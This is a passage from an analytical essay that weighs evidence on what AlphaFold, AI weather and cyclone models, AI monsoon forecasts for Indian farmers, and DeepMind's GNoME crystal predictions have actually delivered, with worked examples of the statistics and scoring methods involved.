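Far more scientists use protein structures than solve them, so Hill and Stein's main test concerns research that builds on structures. AlphaFold's predictions were mostly redundant for proteins that already had an experimental structure, but provided new information about the rest. If structures help research, work on the proteins without experimental structures should have increased relative to work on the others after 2021.

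Hill and Stein took their data from Swiss-Prot, a database whose curators read the literature and link each protein to papers that add solid new knowledge about it. After they removed proteins missing from the database of predictions, 546,646 remained, of which 43,855 (8 per cent) had solved structures and 502,791 did not. They excluded papers that reported structures and counted the rest for each year from 2017 to 2024.

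Before AlphaFold, the average solved protein had about nine times as many papers as the average unsolved one, so it would be unreasonable to expect both to gain the same number. Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead. Their statistical model yields a coefficient b for the extra growth of unsolved proteins, which converts to a percentage as follows:

relative rise = e^b − 1

With every paper counted once for each protein it concerns, b is 0.150 and the relative rise is 16 per cent. Other ways of counting give different answers:

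| Method of counting | Relative rise for unsolved proteins |
|---|---|
| Each paper counts once for every protein it concerns | 16% |
| Each paper is divided equally among its proteins | 22% |
| Only papers about a single protein count | 25% |
| The same three counts, for 2024 alone | 35–40% |
| The same three counts, with a protein treated as solved if a relative sharing 30% of its sequence was | 7–17% |

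The first three rows are averages for 2022 to 2024. The last row is the strictest measure, because a biologist can learn a good deal from the structure of a related protein.

All these rises are relative, and the number of curated papers fell for both groups after 2021. By the first method of counting, it fell by about 39 per cent for solved proteins and 29 per cent for unsolved ones, which is a 16 per cent rise for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones (0.71 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 1.16). Part of the fall may be delay, since curators take time to reach recent papers. That would distort the comparison only if curators were slower with one group than with the other.

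Hill and Stein have good evidence that attention shifted towards unsolved proteins, but not that biologists did more research in total. Their averages imply that unsolved proteins drew roughly 21,000 curated papers a year before AlphaFold and 16,000 afterwards, if papers on several proteins are split among them. If the number had fallen as steeply as it did for solved proteins, the later figure would have been about 13,000. The shift was therefore roughly 3,000 papers a year, which is a real effect but far less than a billion years of research.

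Some other technology that arrived at about the same time as AlphaFold might have caused the shift. Hill and Stein point out that in 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 per cent more often than papers about solved ones, as one would expect if it was driving the shift. But only about 2 per cent of all the protein papers cited it. This makes it harder to attribute a relative rise of 35 to 40 per cent to AlphaFold, because most of the extra papers did not mention it. Hill and Stein suspect that many scientists use the database without citing it. Others may have built on earlier work that used it.

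A separate check supports the direction of the effect. The database generally has no predictions for proteins of 15 amino acids or fewer, so Hill and Stein compared very short unsolved proteins with slightly longer ones that had predictions. Research on the longer ones grew faster, but the estimate for 2024 ranges from twofold to two-hundredfold, so we can infer almost nothing about the size of the effect.

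The results are different for early drug research, in which chemists test whether candidate molecules bind to a chosen protein. Hill and Stein repeated their comparison using published test results from a database called ChEMBL and found a relative rise of 2 per cent for unsolved proteins, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But their wide margin of error implies a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 22 per cent to a rise of about 34 per cent, so there could be an undetected effect as large as the average one in basic research. Drug companies also keep much of their testing private.

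If there really has been no rise, the reason may be that knowing a protein's shape is not enough. Before anyone tests thousands of molecules against a protein, there has to be evidence that it matters in a disease, and biologists are still gathering that evidence for little-studied proteins. Papers on the role of unsolved proteins in disease increased sharply, in relative terms, by 2024. Hill and Stein call this explanation speculative, but they think it more likely than that biologists had already solved all the proteins worth targeting. They doubt the latter because as many as 4,500 proteins may be suitable targets and approved drugs act on only about 15 per cent of them.

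### Why AlphaFold's users deposit more structures

Hassabis and colleagues cite a more favourable result from the Innovation Growth Lab study, which found that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40 per cent more "novel experimental protein structures". Google DeepMind supported the study, but Innovation Growth Lab states that it kept full control of the methods and analysis. It describes the findings as "not conclusive".

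DeepMind's wording merges two separate findings by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson. AlphaFold's users submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures of all kinds than typical structural biologists did, and the users' structures tended to be less like known ones. DeepMind also repeats the finding that papers linked to AlphaFold are twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but leaves out that the researchers who used it saw no such increase. Users published only 2.5 per cent more papers.

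The total could stay flat while AlphaFold users deposited nearly 50 per cent more structures, partly because users were a minority. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024 belonged to papers citing AlphaFold. If AlphaFold caused those researchers to deposit 45 per cent more, then for every 100 structures deposited that year, they would have contributed about 14 without it instead of 20.5, and the total would have been about 94. AlphaFold would then have raised the total by about 7 per cent, an increase that the quarterly fluctuations in Hill and Stein's counts could easily hide.

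But AlphaFold may well have caused much less than 45 per cent, because using it is partly a sign that a researcher was already on the way to depositing a structure. For example, a crystallographer who has just collected good X-ray data on an unusual protein has every reason to use AlphaFold for a template, and will probably deposit a structure soon whether or not AlphaFold helps.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to reduce such self-selection by matching users with non-users who had similar publication records and worked in similar fields. This matching cannot account for what researchers were about to do or how much money their laboratories had just raised. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot tell whether AlphaFold makes researchers more productive or productive researchers adopt it. The figure also compares users with other scientists, so part of the users' advantage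 could come from winning grants and time on X-ray machines that would otherwise have gone to non-users, and that part would not increase total scientific output.

Hill and Stein's comparison of proteins largely avoids the problem, because whether a protein had an experimental structure in July 2021 does not depend on who later decided to use AlphaFold. Their study therefore deserves more weight than the other as evidence of counterfactual benefit.

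Sun and colleagues also looked at which proteins experimenters choose. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited a closely similar protein more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold, the novel share was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It then stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence, a pattern that is hard to explain by other events of the time, such as laboratories reopening after the pandemic.

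The 4.4-point estimate depends on the old decline continuing in a straight line, but the decline might have levelled off anyway. Sun and colleagues also stress that papers citing AlphaFold studied more novel proteins than papers that did not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people studying novel proteins have the most need of AlphaFold and would be overrepresented among its users even if it had not led more people to study such proteins.

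Their work on later research is more persuasive, because it reaches a similar result to Hill and Stein's from different data. Among papers that draw on protein structures, the share about genes whose proteins had no experimental structure was falling until 2021. By 2025 it had risen by about five percentage points relative to other papers about genes. Together with Hill and Stein's results, this is enough to establish the existence claim, because it shows that AlphaFold, which is not an agent, has led biologists to study proteins they would otherwise have neglected.

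### From a structure to a medicine

Much of the public excitement about AlphaFold concerns new medicines. Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein and change what it does. To develop one, researchers establish that a protein matters in a disease, look for molecules that bind to it, improve the best ones, and test those in animals and then in people. Knowing the protein's structure helps most with finding and improving the molecules, because chemists can simulate which ones might fit the binding site before making any, and can then see where to modify a promising one.

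The HIV drug saquinavir shows how a good protein structure can help researchers design a drug. Researchers already knew that the virus needed a certain enzyme to replicate. They published the enzyme's structure in 1989, designed molecules to fit its binding site, and had an approved drug by 1995. Hill and Stein note that this was unusually quick, because regulators had shortened their procedures during the AIDS epidemic. The typical time is 10 to 15 years.

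AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure when no experiment has determined it. Chemistry World's *AlphaFold works with other AI tools* describes a project that combined it with two other AI programs to look for a drug against liver cancer. One program picked out a protein called CDK20, and the other generated molecules to fit the shape that AlphaFold predicted. Within a month of choosing CDK20, the researchers had made seven of the molecules and found one that bound to it, according to GEN, a biotechnology news site. Chemists usually have to change such a molecule a great deal before anyone can test it in people.

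AlphaFold does not provide most of the other information a drug discovery project needs. Proteins move, and some have pockets that stay hidden when the protein is on its own, so a single predicted shape may not show the place where a drug could bind. AlphaFold 2 also does not predict where a drug molecule will sit. AlphaFold 3 does, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports that it was right only about a quarter of the time in the cases least like its training data. Chemists also need to know how tightly the molecule binds. Structure and binding data do not show whether the molecule will poison the liver, how long it will stay in the blood, or whether blocking the protein will make a patient better. Hassabis told Fortune that knowing a protein's structure is "only one small part" of drug discovery, and that only about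 one drug in ten succeeds.

Hassabis responded by founding Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, in 2021. The company's own prediction system placed the molecule correctly in about half of those difficult cases, and it also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. In February 2026 Hassabis said that Isomorphic had about 17 drug programmes and that he hoped some cancer drugs would start moving towards clinical trials by the end of the year. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new investment on 17 November, it reported good preclinical results, and Hassabis still spoke of driving the first programmes "towards clinical trials". The company did not say which drug it would test first or when. By late 2026, none of its drugs appears to have reached a human trial.

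Other companies are harder to be sure about because they seldom publish which programs they used at each step. There seems to be no clear case on record of a drug that depended on AlphaFold and reached human trials. News stories about "AI-designed" drugs don't help much, because "AI" can mean many things. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the candidate closest to approval in the United States is zasocitinib, whose discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

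AlphaFold's database had been public for only about five years by then, so the lack of a medicine is not strong evidence against it. But its benefit to patients is still a forecast. Richardson (2026) argues in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?* that the effects on applied work have been modest so far partly because AlphaFold handles only a small part of drug development. Richardson suspects that much larger effects will need more flexible AI tools, built into the rest of the research process and connected to automated laboratories.

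Isomorphic has already moved some way in that direction. Its announcement describes prediction models working with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason about complex biological systems. If one of its drugs cures people, AlphaFold will deserve some of the credit, but the cure may not be an example of what AI can do without agents.

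## What have AI weather models delivered in daily use?

Weather forecasting is a good second test of the repeatability claim, which holds that the approach behind AlphaFold will work on many other problems. Anyone can check a forecast within days, while it may take another decade to learn what AlphaFold has done for patients. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation supported by 35 countries, has issued AI forecasts every day since February 2025. According to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), the company's newest weather model now supplies forecasts to Google Search and Maps.

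### How a learned forecast works

ECMWF's AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), represents the atmosphere as values for temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels, on a global grid with points about 30 kilometres apart. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) explain in *AIFS Single 1.1.0* that the network takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then treats that prediction as the current state and repeats the step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

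The network learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather, using the years 1979 to 2022. In the first stage of training, it predicted only six hours ahead, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded states. In longer forecasts, the network's output becomes part of its next input, so small errors can grow. A second stage therefore trained the network to forecast from its own outputs, for one step at first and eventually for 12 steps, or three days.

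The first AI weather models produced overly smooth maps because they were trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on either town A or town B, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town has no error half the time. The other half, it is wrong about both towns and has a squared error of 20² + 20² = 800, so its average is 400. A forecast of 10 mm for each town always has a squared error of 10² + 10² = 200. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though it describes weather that will not happen.

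Forecasters deal with uncertainty by running an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. They treat the share of forecasts that contain an event as its probability, so if 15 of 51 bring a storm to a city, the chance is about 30 per cent. Physics-based ensembles have been routine since the 1990s. ECMWF added an AI ensemble of 51 members in July 2025, and Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe how random noise inside the network makes the members differ further. They also describe a training score that judges members together. For members xᵢ and a true outcome y, it is roughly:

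score = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

A lower score is better. The first term penalises distance from the truth, and the second gives credit for spread among the members. If every member predicts 10 mm for town A, the score is 10 − 0 = 10 whether the town gets 20 mm or none. If half the members predict 20 mm and half predict none, the score is 10 − ½ × 10 = 5. The score therefore favours members that each look like real weather.

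### What AIFS takes from physics-based models

Instruments never measure the whole atmosphere at once, so ECMWF fills the gaps by combining its observations with a short forecast from its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The result is an *analysis*, a best estimate of the atmosphere at one moment. ERA5 is a long series of such estimates for the past. AIFS is trained on analyses and starts every new forecast from one, so it depends on a physics-based model for both.

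An upgrade in May 2026 showed this dependence. ECMWF improved how IFS handles the ocean, sea ice and the snow on that ice, which changed the analyses. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the existing AI models made worse forecasts when they started from the improved analyses. Retraining them with five months of trial data from the upgraded system helped, and ECMWF released the result as version 2.

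The repair was incomplete, as version 2's errors for Arctic surface temperature were about 30 per cent larger than version 1's had been before the upgrade. But that comparison treats each system's own analysis as the truth. The losses are less evident when forecasts are compared with actual measurements, and by that standard the AI ensemble still generally beat the upgraded physics-based one in the Arctic.

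Newer models draw more on raw observations. According to *WeatherNext 3*, the research paper on Google's model, the best earlier AI models inherited any bias in the analyses. Google's model also takes in fresh satellite data, and its training included weather station measurements. But as long as AIFS starts from IFS analyses, a government that closed the physics-based system to save money would also cut off the AI forecasts.

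### ECMWF's results, and a test at 9,000 weather stations

ECMWF runs AIFS and IFS side by side, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS had smaller errors than IFS for most variables, near the ground and higher up, typically by 5 to 15 per cent in forecasts several days ahead. Its rain forecasts were about 10 per cent better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra notice. By comparison, an upgrade in late 2024 improved the physics-based ensemble by several per cent, its largest gain from a single upgrade since 2011.

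An AIFS forecast also uses about a thousandth of the energy of an IFS forecast, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026). The saving applies only to the forecast itself. ECMWF still has to prepare the analysis, and training AIFS takes about three days on a supercomputer.

Version 2 introduced ECMWF's first AI forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover, and ECMWF (2026) reports that both improve on the physics-based ones. Version 2's single forecast is also less blurred than before. The sharper forecast has slightly worse scores on some standard error measures, for the reason the two towns illustrate, but Chantry and colleagues judged it more useful.

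Kocsis and Baran's own study is much less favourable to AIFS. They compared the two ensembles with wind measurements from 9,246 weather stations around the world between September and November 2025. On the ensemble score above, the raw AI forecasts were about 4 per cent worse than the physics-based ones at every lead time from one to 15 days. Both ensembles scored worse than a baseline that used each station's 50 most recent wind readings as the range of possibilities.

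One reason is that a forecast for a grid point describes a wide area, while a station measures the wind at one spot, perhaps in a valley or on a ridge. Both ensembles were also too narrow, so the true wind speed fell outside their range too often. Weather services commonly correct such faults with statistics. In Kocsis and Baran's more successful method, the corrected forecast is a bell curve cut off at zero, with its centre and width given by:

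centre = a + b² × (ensemble average)

width² = c² + d² × (ensemble variance)

They fitted a, b, c and d separately for each station and forecast range, using the previous 60 days. The corrected forecasts beat the baseline for the first 11 days, and most of the gap between the AI and physics-based forecasts disappeared. The physics-based forecasts were significantly better only up to day four and on day 15.

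This study doesn't refute ECMWF's figures, because it covers only one variable over 11 weeks and Lang and Magnusson had already reported that the physics-based ensemble did better on wind speed at stations. Kocsis and Baran suggest that the physics-based ensemble's finer grid, with points 9 kilometres apart, may explain part of its lead. But ECMWF's technical advisers concluded that AIFS does better on wind speed, especially over Europe and flat land, so which system is better probably varies by place and season. ECMWF has since upgraded both systems. For a wind farm that corrects its forecasts anyway, the two were nearly interchangeable beyond day four, which leaves cost as the main difference.

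### Extreme weather

A model can score well on average and still forecast poorly the rare events that do the most damage. Blurring and a coarse grid both tend to flatten extremes. Moldovan and colleagues found that over Europe in 2023, an early version of AIFS predicted drizzle too often and falls of more than 10 mm too rarely. It sometimes predicted negative rainfall. They added a final step that turns negative amounts into zero, and trained the network with this step in place so that any negative output could mean "dry". This greatly reduced the false drizzle and improved rain forecasts by up to 12 per cent, but it addressed light rain rather than the missing heavy falls.

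Heavy rain was still a weakness in April 2025, when Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm on the southern Alps in 24 hours. Both of ECMWF's ensembles showed early that an extreme event was possible but predicted too little rain, and Lang and Magnusson found that the AI ensemble's shortfall was larger. Two weeks later, the AI ensemble predicted a heatwave in France better than the physics-based ensemble did. From about a week ahead, its predicted temperatures were higher and closer to those recorded.

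Two cases can't settle how well AI predicts extreme events, which Gascón, Haiden and Vannière (2026), in *Forecasting extremes*, call an open question. They set out to test this systematically by comparing AIFS with physics-based forecasts on grids of 9 and 4.4 kilometres. Until such comparisons are complete, keeping both kinds of model is safest. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the physics-based one as "indispensable" for fine detail.

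AIFS has a similarly mixed record on tropical cyclones. It predicts their paths better than IFS does but underestimates their winds. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that AIFS's intensity forecasts in 2025 were worse than simple historical averages. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut these errors to about a third in tests on the 2025 storms, but so far the correction applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

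### Hurricanes: DeepMind's model and the human forecasters

Google DeepMind developed a separate cyclone model in partnership with the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), whose forecasters predict each storm's path and strongest winds for up to five days ahead. They issue a new forecast every six hours and check them all after the season. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, measure skill against a baseline that uses only a storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms:

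skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The official Atlantic forecasts for 2025 missed a storm's position two days ahead by 53 nautical miles on average. Their skill at that range was 72 per cent, so the baseline must have missed by about 190. Very few models do better than the official forecast, because the forecasters see most of the models' output before they decide. DeepMind's did so in its first season, and again in 2026 according to figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, which Local 10 published:

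| | Path of the storm | Strength of the winds |
|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic, 2025** | DeepMind slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead | NHC better at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise about equal |
| **Eastern Pacific, 2025** | DeepMind better from 48 to 120 hours ahead | NHC among the best at every range |
| **Atlantic and Pacific, 2026, to 6 September** | DeepMind better by up to 30 per cent at five days | About equal |

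The 2025 comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model was not yet available. NHC's forecasters also began using AI guidance that season, so the official forecasts probably include some of the model's skill, and the comparison doesn't fully separate human forecasting from AI. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts broke accuracy records from one to five days ahead. Storms there were somewhat easier to predict than usual, and nobody knows how much of the remaining improvement came from AI.

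Human forecasters were still better than the models at detecting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Their forecasts also changed less from one update to the next than those of several leading models. Both comparisons pool data from 2023 to 2025, so they are weak evidence about a model introduced in 2025.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, allows a more direct comparison. DeepMind's forecasts of its path had much smaller errors than the official ones, but swung back and forth before they settled. NHC moved its forecast steadily east, and Franklin thought NHC found the right path sooner. NHC knowingly gives up a little accuracy for steadiness, which has practical value because officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again.

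In October, AI models had a clear success with Hurricane Isaias. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall in Florida to within a few hours, while the two main physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

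These results come from few storms, especially in the Atlantic, which had ten named storms and only one hurricane, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific, so most of the 2026 evidence comes from there. Even so, the lead in predicting storm paths has held for two seasons in a row, so it is unlikely to be luck.

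Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that the model, which is now open source, can give an extra day of warning. Whether that day saves lives depends on what officials and residents do with it, which accuracy scores don't measure. There seems to be no published estimate of lives saved. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett, then NHC's science officer, answered "a resounding 'no'" when asked whether AI will replace forecasters. Hogsett's reason was that people must still weigh conflicting models and explain the danger to the public. Karnofsky had this division of labour in mind for tool AI, with people using the model's predictions to decide whether to issue a warning.

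### The monsoon forecasts of 2025

Many Indian farmers plant when the summer rains begin. A false start can ruin them, because seeds that sprout in an early wet spell may die in the dry weeks that follow. India's weather service predicts well when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date is little help in predicting when the rains will start elsewhere. In May and June 2025, the agriculture ministry sent local forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead.

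To choose its models, a team based at the University of Chicago first tested six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based IFS on past monsoons (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026, *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*). Up to 15 days ahead, most predicted the start of the rains about two days more accurately than the historical average did. Beyond that, most had little or no advantage. The team chose AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with neural networks. The University of Chicago says these two consistently beat the others, but Masiwal and colleagues found no consistent winner and chose partly for practical reasons.

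Most of the models were also overconfident. The usual penalty for this is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the rains arrive in 60 per cent of the cases where a model gives them a 90 per cent chance. Its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. A forecast of 60 per cent in those cases would have reduced the penalty to 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

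The team set a strict condition for release. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, argue that some farmers will take a forecast at face value, so it can harm them unless it is better than what they already believe. The historical average is too weak a stand-in for those beliefs, because a farmer can see whether the rains have come. Aitken and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of a farmer's expectations from 124 years of rain-gauge records. Each week without rain, it rules out the dates that have passed and rescales the rest:

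P(next week, given no rains yet) = P(next week) ÷ P(no rains yet)

In one region, the rains begin after 26 June in about 21 per cent of years, and in the week after that date in 9 per cent. For a farmer still waiting for the rains on 26 June, the chance that they begin in the coming week is therefore 0.09 ÷ 0.21, or roughly 42 per cent.

Raw AI forecasts failed this test beyond one week, partly because the team counted a wet spell as the true start only if no ten-day dry spell followed within 30 days. Predicting that directly would require forecasting rain up to two months ahead, which current AI models can't do.

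The solution was to blend the farmer's expected probabilities with the rainfall that the two AI models predict. For each area, a regression combines them into the chance that the rains will start in each of the next four weeks. It gives more weight to a predicted wet spell at times of year when such spells usually last. It can also rely on the AI models for next week and on the historical record for week four.

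The blend passed the test. For 2000 to 2024, its Brier score one week ahead was about 15 per cent better than that of the farmer's expectations and 25 per cent better than that of the historical average. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted to four weeks. Both AI models had trained on many of those years, so these results may overstate their skill. On the monsoons of 1965 to 1978, which were outside their training data, the gains were smaller and lasted to three weeks.

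In 2025, the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. A farmer who saw the early arrival might have planted too soon, but the forecasts correctly predicted the pause. They scored about 20 per cent better than the historical average, although Aitken and colleagues explain that this was partly because the average did so badly that year. But in seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had already started, by the team's definition, before the first message went out.

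In tests by Masiwal and colleagues, the physics-based model IFS did better than NeuralGCM on one measure of probability forecasts up to 30 days ahead and worse on another, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the choice of AI. The small amount of computing AI models need explains more of it. The team could rerun the same version of an AI model over decades of past monsoons, which let them test it and fit the blend. Countries without a supercomputer can run such models too. The main benefit of using AI here instead of a physics-based model may be that it made local forecasts affordable.

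Some evidence suggests that farmers acted on the messages. Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025) reports that in telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31 to 52 per cent of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions. Most of the changes were to when they prepared the land and sowed. But the surveys covered only farmers to whom the ministry had sent forecasts, so there is no comparison group to indicate how many would have changed their plans anyway.

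*Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, by PxD, the nonprofit that helped design the messages, describes a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha. Some blocks (subdivisions of districts) got voice calls as well as texts, while others got only texts. A survey asked 1,007 farmers in the first group and 1,051 in the second about planting, costs and harvests. Since both groups were sent forecasts, the comparison can show what the calls added but not what a forecast is worth to a farmer who would otherwise have had none.

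Michael Kremer, a Nobel-winning economist who co-directs the Chicago initiative, says that such forecasts probably bring farmers more than $100 for every dollar a government spends. His figure is a projection rather than a measured result from 2025. It has some support from an earlier experiment in about 250 villages in Telangana, where researchers gave farmers a monsoon forecast a month ahead. The University of Chicago reports that these farmers tailored their investments to the forecast, saved money and avoided losses. For the 2025 programme itself, there appears to be no published estimate of income gains or lives saved.

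Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's harvests or profits would be a poor measure of a forecast's value. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year. If the rains then turn out well, that farmer earns less than a neighbour who ignored the forecast, just as someone who buys fire insurance is poorer in a year without a fire. They propose looking instead at whether farmers change their decisions, since people who understand a forecast correctly will act on it only if they expect to be better off. The argument is sound, but changed decisions can show only that a forecast had some value, not how much it was worth to the average farmer.

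## Has AI found useful new materials?

Nobody can fully check a predicted crystal until a chemist makes it. Chemists have made very few of the hundreds of thousands that AI systems have proposed, so most of the argument about AI and materials is about how useful a prediction is on its own.

### What makes a crystal stable

Batteries, solar panels and computer chips depend on inorganic crystals, and AI searches mostly look for stable ones. A crystal is stable if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by regrouping into a mixture of other compounds.

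Take two imaginary elements, A and B, which form a known compound AB. Chemists usually state energies relative to the pure elements, so A and B each count as 0. Suppose AB has an energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and a program proposes a new crystal, A₃B, at −0.15. A₃B has a lower energy than separate A and B, which looks promising. But its four atoms could also regroup into two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB:

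energy of the mixture = ½ × 0 + ½ × (−0.40) = −0.20 eV per atom

The mixture's energy is lower, so A₃B is unstable. At −0.25 it would be stable, by a margin of 0.05.

A₃B would no longer be stable if someone later found another compound, A₂B, at −0.36, because A₃B could then split into A and A₂B, with an average energy of ¾ × (−0.36) = −0.27. On a graph of energy against composition, the stable compounds form a boundary that chemists call the *convex hull*. A crystal above the hull is unstable, though it may last a very long time, as diamond does.

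### GNoME and its headline numbers

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner et al., 2023) describes GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for finding stable crystals. In each round, GNoME proposed candidates by replacing some or all of the atoms of one element in known crystals with atoms of another, which produced more than a billion candidates over the project. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy from its atoms and their neighbours. The team checked the most promising candidates with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical approximation that is much slower than the network but more reliable. The results became training data for the next round, whether or not the network had been right. A second version started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.

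Over six rounds, the share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent, and from under 3 per cent to 33 per cent for the formula-only version. GNoME began with about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database whose data and methods took a decade to develop, according to Berkeley Lab. It therefore depended on earlier work, as AlphaFold did, but DFT calculations could also check its predictions and produce more data fairly easily, without a laboratory.

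DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), led with the largest of three numbers, which count very different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| **2.2 million** | Predicted crystals that are stable when compared with the compounds in earlier databases |
| **381,000** | Those that remain stable when they also compete with one another, as A₃B had to compete with A₂B |
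| **736** | Predicted crystals that match ones other scientists had made independently |

The 736 matches are good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but they don't show that it produced any benefit, because scientists made those crystals without it. DeepMind called the discoveries "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". Like the billion years credited to AlphaFold, this figure counts every prediction as a finished experiment.

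### New, credible and useful?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri proposed that a predicted material should be novel, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of crystals that were all three. They noted that about 42,000 of the 384,870 entries in GNoME's published list, or 11 per cent, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and promethium, many of which are available only in minute amounts. They also objected to a prediction that combined two metal atoms with 30 fluorine atoms, many of them in loose fluorine molecules, which are unknown in real fluorides.

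Their main objection concerns disorder. GNoME's calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero, with every element in its own fixed positions. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, because far more disordered arrangements exist than ordered ones. If two elements mix in equal shares, this lowers the crystal's free energy by

k × T × ln 2 per mixed atom

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. In a furnace at 1,000 °C, this comes to about 0.076 eV. The predicted order will survive there only if it saves more energy than that.

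In many GNoME crystals, keeping similar elements in separate positions barely lowers the energy. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) reports calculations for 23 entries with this kind of arrangement. Rearranging those elements raised the energy by a median of 0.0001 eV per atom, compared with 0.036 eV for ten crystals known from experiments. The 23 came from entries that already looked suspicious, so they are not typical of the whole list. But *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025), which describes a rival database, used a machine-learning model to estimate that 80 to 84 per cent of all GNoME's crystals would be disordered in reality. If that is right, some 60,000 to 75,000 of the 381,000 could still have the predicted order.

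Disorder matters for novelty because the disordered version is often a compound chemists already know. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and matched each to a known crystal with essentially the same structure, usually after allowing similar elements to mix. But ten is a small sample. Even if a quarter of the list were strikingly novel, a random ten would include no such crystals about 6 per cent of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the list to contain some novel compounds, and they considered the underlying approach sound.

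In *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims. It said other scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. The second point fairly answers the complaint that the structures are familiar, since a new combination of elements can have new properties. That point doesn't answer the objection about disorder, and neither point shows that any of the crystals is useful.

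GNoME is a harmless example of Bostrom's point about strong searches. It searched for crystals with low computed energy, and its score did not account for disorder, radioactivity or usefulness. It produced a long list of crystals that met the criterion but that few chemists would want to make.

### The A-Lab

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Berkeley that tries to make predicted crystals. *Nature* published the paper on the same day as the GNoME paper. A program trained on published recipes suggests up to five ways to make each target. Robot arms mix and heat the powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays, and other software uses the X-ray pattern to identify the compounds that have formed. If less than half the product is the target, the A-Lab chooses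 a new recipe based on the reactions it has recorded, which makes it more like an agent than GNoME is.

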